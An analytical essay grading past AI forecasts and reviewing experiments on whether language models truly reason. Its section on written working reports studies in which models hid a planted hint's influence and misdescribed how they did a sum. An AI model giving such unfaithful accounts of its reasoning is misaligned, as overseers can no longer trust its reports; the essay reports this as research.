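The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, experts expected annual growth of about 3.5% to 4% (summaries of the study differ) and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or roughly ten million lost jobs. The richest tenth of Americans would hold 80% of the country's wealth, the highest share since 1939, according to the team's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

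Even in the rapid scenario, experts expect participation in 2050 to be nearly nine-tenths of what it is now. That would be surprising if machines could do *every* task better and more cheaply, but in the scenario this is true only of "many" tasks, and people have twenty years to move into the remaining work. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. An economist who predicts 2.5% growth could therefore accept the twenty-year forecast for cognitive tasks and still expect most people to have jobs in 2046.

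## How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives 1960. No machine came close to doing this by 1980, or even by 1985. The reasons Simon was wrong are relevant here because his forecast is nearly the same as today's.

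Simon wasn't predicting mass unemployment, since in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in manual work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. That seems too generous to Simon, who said machines would be able to do *any* work and treated what it would be profitable to use them for as a separate question. This is close to the distinction between feasibility and adoption.

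Early forecasts were optimistic partly because many researchers believed that great chess play contained the core of human intellect, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to mastering everything else. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would become world champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the machine that did it, Deep Blue, could only play chess. Researchers also expected to learn fairly soon how people think and then program a machine to think the same way. But their programs worked on carefully simplified problems and failed on messier ones, and most of the field had recognized this by the mid-1970s.

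Simon wrongly assumed that success on well-defined problems such as chess would carry over to messy ones. Anyone who forecasts from AI's success in mathematics today could be making the same mistake. Today's models are far more general than Deep Blue, but this assumption is still the weakest step in the argument.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky of MIT, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that machines would manage all but a few kinds of intellectual work within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is his most famous forecast, but he may not have made it. He denied it as soon as he saw the article and later called the quotation "made up". The article also gave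 Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, which makes Minsky's denial easier to believe.

The founders were bolder than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. A straight line through the middle group puts the median at

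20 + 30 × (50 − 27) ÷ 32 ≈ 42 years

or about 2014. The typical computer scientist of 1972 was therefore too early as well, but the large minority who said more than 50 years were right.

### Whether "twenty years away" is a habit

Forecasters often postpone the dates they predict. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994. His date had moved 16 years later in eight years.

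In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke that AI is always twenty years away against 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and calculated how far ahead that year was. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had much the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters with a known age chose a date within five years of their own life expectancy.

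The habit of predicting human-level AI in about twenty years is real but modest, since two-thirds of the experts gave other forecasts. One proposed motive is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem important, yet late enough that nobody can refute the forecast during the forecaster's current career. The similarity between expert and amateur forecasts is a stronger reason to doubt the experts. People become good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback on a date for human-level AI.

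The failure of earlier forecasts doesn't show that twenty years is wrong now. Suppose someone had said "within twenty years" every year since 1960, and machines overtake people in 2040. That person would have been wrong sixty times, from 1960 to 2019, and right from 2020 on. We would see a long run of failures whether success was close or still a century away, so the failures are better evidence about the forecasters than about when machines will overtake people.

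The wait researchers predict for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in December 2024, a drop of 27 years over about eight and a half. If they were just repeating a habit, the wait should have stayed about the same. Hinton fits that pattern better, because his deadline has moved later as time has passed.

### The milestones of 2016

Researchers became warier of predicting early dates after the 1970s, and many of their recent errors have been dates that were too late. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, which covered 32 milestones and whole occupations. The survey is a good test because it included dates for particular achievements. The dates below are the years when the researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

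| Achievement | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Late: robots can fold T-shirts, but slowly |
| Translate popular languages as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time or a year early |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions, using a general-purpose robot | 2024 | Apparently late |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | About three years early |
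| Drive a truck | 2027 | Achieved in restricted places, such as mines |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Too early to grade |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Over twenty years early |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Too early to grade |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | About 2060 | Mostly achieved, over thirty years early |

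Some of these grades are judgment calls. Translation and essay writing improved gradually, and the table uses GPT-4's release in early 2023 as the date for essays. The Putnam grade is an inference, since a system that can settle famous open problems can surely match the best students. OpenAI's October results meet only the proving part of the last row, because the company supplied the problems instead of having the system choose them.

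The researchers' forecasts were close for language, but they expected progress in mathematics far too late and in manual work too early. They expected a robot to fold laundry nearly forty years before a computer could do publishable mathematics, but the mathematics came first. They made this mistake even though they knew, or could have known, about Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. The survey therefore shows that forecasters can overestimate AI as well as underestimate it, and the overestimates matter a great deal to a forecast that includes physical work such as plumbing.

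### Recent forecasts that were too slow

The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, came in November. People helped with both proofs, so how much credit AI deserves is debatable, but their help can't account for an error of 28 years.

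Forecasters who were asked an easier version of the question did better. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted success in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because it would need a new insight. In this case success came surprisingly early, although people usually take that kind of uncertainty as a reason to expect delay.

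Forecasts of benchmark scores had smaller errors of the same kind. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his fellow members of the expert panel, forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

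Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same proportional gain from 10% leads to 20%, not 12%. Anyone who thinks in percentage points will predict too little progress in the early stages of almost every benchmark.

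In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The superforecasters did worse than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances both groups had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result that happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
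|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four results was at most 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely one. It would be about one in 32,000 if the results were independent, but they aren't, because the same progress drove them all. It is much easier to believe that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress than that they were this unlucky.

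The forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than simply extending the current trend.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the same tournament's long-range questions. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test and a few other tests was 2060, against 2046 for the experts. The superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply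 as that would. The second event is probably harder, but it also had twenty more years to happen, so these figures were never very reliable. By spring 2026 the expert panel's superforecasters expected AGI much sooner.

Not every group underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, most of them junior AI professionals who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median was too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs (88%, against a result of 81%).

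The respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no connection between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-run risks. Accurate predictions of the 2025 benchmarks are therefore little reason to trust a forecaster's predictions for 2046.

### Grading the boldest forecasts

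*AI 2027* is the easiest bold forecast to grade because it contains so many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number with what happened and estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. The estimate was about 65% of the predicted pace in February and about 75% by July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

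The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025 but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario also correctly predicted that agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents took off.

They are grading their own work, and the result depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from about 65% to 75% or more. The time horizon trend was running at 104% of the pace of their central model but only 66% of the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. They disclose both problems and chose the lower overall figure.

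The scenario came out in April 2025 and has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, 33 months later. At a constant 65% of that pace it would arrive after

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

or in mid-2029. For superintelligence to come after 2046, the average pace would have to be below about 13% of the scenario's. This sounds like overwhelming support for the twenty-year forecast, but it isn't, because everything graded so far comes from the early part of the story, in which benchmarks and revenue rise. The later part, in which AI takes over its own development, is much more speculative, and success with the first part is weak evidence for it. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months *ahead* of the scenario. That is the first result to bear directly on the later part, and it comes from one company.

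Famous individuals have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Four of the five it had settled by September were wrong. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, but that autumn the best agent failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The site also counts Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss.

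Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 was also wrong, though his own company, Anthropic, reached that level soon afterward. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding agent said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer.

Only one of the five forecasts was right. Eliezer Yudkowsky bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Paul Christiano bet against him. Christiano, one of the most alarmed forecasters of 2026, had therefore expected slower progress than occurred. These five cases were chosen because they are famous, and they are too few to give a general success rate.

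In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and the country is short of them. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast wrong for this reason. These figures show that Hinton's advice was wrong, but not whether machines read scans better than people. Either the machines weren't good enough, or the job involves much more than reading scans, which Hinton didn't take into account.

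Larger groups have been more sensible about the economy than well-known individuals, who made most of the exaggerated claims about jobs. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But they underestimated revenue, which is also a measure of adoption. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Businesses have bought AI faster than even enthusiasts expected. It is too soon to grade the 2030 growth forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

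Todd's October 2026 review makes the fullest case that people have underestimated AI, but he is assessing a view he already held. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now concludes that he was too cautious. His review also covers just 18 months, during which progress was unusually fast. To his credit, he reports his errors in both directions, including a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he says may prove too high.

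### How far to adjust the chance by 2046

Long-range forecasts have been so inaccurate that no median date, whether 2030 or 2070, deserves much confidence. That is a reason to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, but not a reason to prefer an earlier or later date.

Recent errors do favour an earlier date for cognitive work. The panel's experts were about five years late on LiveCodeBench Pro. If they are also five years late on AGI, their real chance for 2046 is the one they now give for 2051. Using their 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, with the 80% chance that AGI comes this century, that is

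0.8 × (50% + 25% × 1/15) ≈ 41%

instead of 33%. If they are ten years late, it is 48%. Even a large correction therefore only brings this group close to an even bet.

The smaller correction is easier to defend. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems that a program can mark, but AGI also requires judgment and lasting memory, and nobody has shown that experts underestimate progress in those areas. The panel answered after many of these surprises, though before the autumn's mathematics results, so it had probably allowed for some of them already.

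HLMI is different because it includes all manual work, such as folding laundry. The 2016 researchers were too optimistic about such work, and mathematical proofs don't help robots do it. Some forecasts were too early and others too late, so there is little reason to raise or lower the 52–58% chance of HLMI.

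## Whether today's models reason: the experiments

People who expect AI's success in mathematics to spread to the remaining tasks assume that whatever produced the proofs will also work on unfamiliar problems. Sceptics reply that language models don't truly reason, so they will fail on problems that don't fit familiar patterns.

"Truly reason" can mean solving new problems that take several steps, solving them by following the logic instead of matching them to remembered examples, or understanding what one is doing. Experimenters can test problem solving directly, by setting new problems and marking the answers. They can study how a model solves problems only indirectly, by changing a problem to see whether the model still solves it, reading the steps the model writes out, or looking inside the network. No experiment that both sides accept tests understanding separately from the other two,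 and the dispute over understanding is mostly philosophical.

The twenty-year forecast requires only that machines solve the problems. But how they solve them is a clue to how many other tasks they will be able to do, because a system that relies on matching new problems to familiar ones should do badly at tasks that don't closely resemble any it has seen.

### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers used school arithmetic to test for pattern matching. They turned problems from a popular benchmark into templates so they could change the names and numbers but keep the logic. Someone who understands the logic of the original problem can also solve the new versions. The models' accuracy generally fell when the numbers changed, and adding one irrelevant sentence cut it by up to 65%. In the best-known example, models subtracted five kiwis from a total because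 the problem mentioned that five were smaller than average.

The models of 2024 evidently relied on patterns to some extent. But the largest drops in accuracy came from small models, and the researchers didn't test the altered problems on people, who also make mistakes when a problem includes irrelevant details.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Some of the same researchers then moved on to puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles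 the number of moves and adds one:

moves for n discs = 2ⁿ − 1

That is 31 moves for five discs, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five discs. Like the other models tested, all of which wrote out a chain of thought before answering, it began to fail at seven or eight discs and soon failed every time. As the models approached total failure, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method made no difference. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, which it failed even when the solution took only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of the larger river crossings. The contrast between the two puzzles is their best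 evidence for pattern matching, because difficulty seems to depend on how familiar a puzzle is as well as on its length.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. (Claude Opus, one of the models under discussion, did most of the writing.) A move takes about ten tokens to write, and the models could write at most 64,000:

ten discs: 10 × 1,023 = 10,230 tokens

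fifteen discs: 10 × 32,767 = 327,670 tokens

Even a model that knew every move for fifteen discs would have failed, because the full answer is five times longer than the model could write. Lawsen also noticed that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people in a three-seat boat, yet models had scored zero for not solving those versions.

Apple's researchers dropped both the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs, but their main result still held. The output limit explains the failures at fifteen discs but not those at eight, where a full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens and the models typically made their first wrong move around the 40th of 255.

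Lawsen's revised explanation is that models stop early even when they have room to continue. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. *Lost in Context* (2026) tested six models on up to 12 discs and sorted their failures into those due to a lack of ability and those due to "context anxiety", roughly a tendency to cut long answers short. It attributed 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's to context anxiety, but only 11% of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's. These are shares of each model's failures, not failure rates. They suggest that Lawsen was largely right about the models Apple tested, and that a model with little context anxiety still fails for lack of ability.

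### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, with more puzzles, of nine kinds, and stronger models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They found that accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and gains on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. They argue that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to brittle shortcuts.

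A sudden collapse in accuracy is weak evidence that a model isn't following the right method. Accuracy would also collapse suddenly for someone who follows the right method but occasionally slips, just as a machine that succeeds at each task 95% of the time usually fails at a job of twenty linked tasks. Each extra disc doubles the number of chances to slip. The table assumes slips are independent.

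| Chance of getting each move right | 5 discs | 8 discs | 10 discs | 12 discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |

Utsho and colleagues themselves give the formula behind these figures and say it leads to a sharp collapse. Their finding that gains on one puzzle don't carry over to others is harder to explain by slips alone.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed the idea of accumulated slips further. They found that independent errors fit the data badly. In their account, the errors arise in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Small inaccuracies add up over a long task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which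 an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200, although the model works in exactly the same way throughout.

In tests on eight repetitive tasks, with three models and about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted most of the results closely but failed completely in one case. The tests also gave some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic, which supports Apple's side. Still, if two numbers can predict most of the failures, there is little need to suppose that reasoning breaks down at a particular size.

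### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the fifteen-disc puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate. The standard program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, which makes the result less impressive. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a model could have memorised it, and compare using code to letting software do the integration in a mathematics exam.

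*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) separates writing code from running it. Two small models first solved a step of a long reasoning problem with a program. After that, they could still see the program and its output but couldn't run any more code. Their accuracy was 0.4% or less, and letting them reflect and revise didn't raise it. When the larger model could run code, one run was often enough to solve even a much longer problem.

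So these models needed a machine to carry out the steps, as most people would for 32,767 moves. Testing models without tools is a reasonable way to study how a network thinks, but the forecast doesn't require that restriction, since an AI accountant could use a spreadsheet.

### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar puzzles

Apple's puzzles are old and famous, but François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that memory would help as little as possible. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report leading scores only on puzzles they haven't published.

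ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) found that people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The score depended on how many moves a system took as well as on whether it solved the games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring divided the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten first-time players by the AI's number, then squared the result. An AI that took 100 moves where the person took ten would get 1% for a level it had solved.

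The foundation that runs the tests examined 160 replays from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were more revealing than the scores. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris and Breakout. A sceptic would expect this mistake from a pattern matcher.

Scores then rose sharply. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month and GPT-6 at 99.95% at the start of September. The latest figures in the table below come from the same list, except the one in the last row, which comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

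| Test | How people did | Best AI score by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every puzzle | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model's reasoning between moves | People solved every game | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, keeping only the notes the model chose to write | The same | 81.2% |

A model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. The model's score tripled once the software kept its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with its reasoning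 preserved. The higher figure seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move, though ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it solved, but now says this is true only of brute-force methods.

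Developers may have trained their models on games similar to those in the tests, which would make the tests less unfamiliar than they look. Guanghan Ning, who has a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Claude Opus 5 had improved much less on those games than on ARC-AGI-3. The model stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Ning thinks this is consistent with the model having been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replies that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Results from two games are very weak evidence for either view.

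A model doesn't need general intelligence to score well on the first version of ARC-AGI. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model, trained only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76% of the public puzzles in that version but only about 17% in the second. Specialised training of this kind can't explain why the leading models do well on all three versions and on much else.

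### Whether the written working is the real working

Researchers could learn how a model reached its answer by reading its chain of thought, if the chain of thought were a reliable record. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it is in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

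A chain of thought can therefore leave out the real cause of an answer, but the written steps may still help the model reach it. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, whereas the later steps of a long calculation depend on the earlier results. Raju and Netrapalli cite mathematical proofs that writing out intermediate steps increases what this type of network can compute.

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal signals instead of relying on what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal signals that represented Texas and led to the answer Austin. When they replaced those signals with the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model was identifying the state as an intermediate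 step, and that step affected its answer.

In the same study, the researchers examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another calculated the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had calculated the answer, but not in the way it described. Classifying this as either reasoning or pattern matching seems too crude, since the pathways use learned regularities about numbers that also work for sums the model has never seen.

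These findings have limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only part of what the model did. They also tested a small model on short questions, which is very different from producing a research proof.

### What the new proofs add

The models can't have recalled the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis or the Navier–Stokes result, because nobody had written them before. The proofs are therefore very strong evidence that AI can solve new problems that take many steps. They don't show how the models found them, because Lean checks only the finished proof.

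Checking also makes long proofs much easier than long puzzles done by hand. If the writers of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis had made one error per million lines and had no checker, the chance of a perfect proof would have been

0.999999^17,000,000 ≈ 0.00000004

or about one in 24 million. Lean rejects a bad step as soon as the model submits it, so the model can try again before errors accumulate. This is how AI can produce an enormous valid proof and still lose its place in a much shorter puzzle.

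The models may just recombine known techniques on a vast scale and discard whatever fails. The ARC Prize team's summary of the year tends towards this view. According to Faisal, it says AI can exhaustively work through open problems once people have formalised them. That description fits the huge effort on Navier–Stokes better than October's single-prompt results. There are far too many possible proofs to search blindly in a few hours of computing, so something must have directed the model towards promising steps. It could have been a grasp of the logic or a very refined sense of which patterns tend to work, and human mathematicians rely on both.

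### What researchers still dispute

Lawsen and Shojaee's team at Apple disagree mainly about how to describe what the models did. Lawsen regards writing out hundreds of moves as typing, whereas Shojaee's team treats it as a basic part of reasoning. The team asked how a model that can't follow steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. That argument is much less convincing now that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code.

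Researchers also disagree about how much a model's failures should count against it. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence, because people also make mistakes and nobody can do everything (their case is described in Johnson's article for the university). Astra beat ARC Prize's hardest test, but the foundation does not call it AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Neither side claims to know how the models achieve their results. Leon Bergen, one of the four scholars, says "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them.

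ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. The October mathematics results suggest that AI may do better on it than sceptics expect, at least where a program can check the answer.

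## Whether the question of true reasoning will stop mattering

Researchers may never agree on whether AI models truly reason, and some people think they won't have to. They argue that what matters about a system is what it can do, so the dispute will be moot once machines outperform people at nearly everything.

"Moot" could mean that people will stop arguing about the question, or that nothing will depend on the answer. One could happen without the other, since people sometimes lose interest in questions that still matter and keep arguing about questions of little consequence, such as whether a tomato is a fruit.

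The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a strong version of the argument in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, part of a 2022 debate with the psychologist. He said we can call aeroplanes and smartphones "mere tools" only because people can still do so much that they can't, and asked whether a tool that did everything important better than us would still be just a tool. Pinker doubted that there would ever be one. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which are easy to imagine but don't come from any single technology, and pointed out that even driving had proved very hard to automate. Aaronson replied that a 19th-century sceptic could have said the same about a single device for doing sums, playing music and talking to friends.

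### Turing, Dijkstra and Hinton

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes, and that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

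Machines met Turing's standard for the imitation game roughly 25 years late. Johnson reports that in a March 2025 test, interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing's prediction that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted has only half come true. People casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but anyone who says it in earnest can still expect an argument. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1995 that computers had already been thinking for 35 years. Three decades later the other side still isn't convinced, which is decent evidence that success alone doesn't stop people arguing.

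Even if everyone started to talk as Turing expected, that wouldn't show that nothing depends on the answer. Turing himself thought it absurd to settle whether machines think by opinion poll.

The best-known comparison comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in *The threats to computing science* (Dijkstra, 1984) that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but that has no bearing on what submarines can do. The same talk gives little support to people who expect machines to overtake us, though. Dijkstra called it a "dogma" that machines can do whatever we do "better and cheaper", which is almost the wording of the HLMI definition, and he complained that word processors had made manuscripts worse.

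His comparison works because engineers know how a submarine moves, so only the choice of word is left to argue about. Nobody can yet explain in the same detail how a language model finds a proof. People who ask whether it reasons are often asking a factual question about how it works, and the answer could help predict what it will get wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton thinks the question still matters, and that models already reason and understand. He told his New York audience in May that a model can reason its way to a conclusion that contradicts something else it believes, then learn from the inconsistency without any new data. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton compared people's resistance to this idea with their resistance to Copernicus and Darwin, and that he saw nothing about us "that the AIs won't get in the end". If Hinton is right, the argument will end because one side has won. He also thinks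 a great deal depends on what kind of beings we are making, above all on whether they care about us, so his position doesn't support the view that only performance matters.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching one set of shapes with another and passes out answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, even though he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

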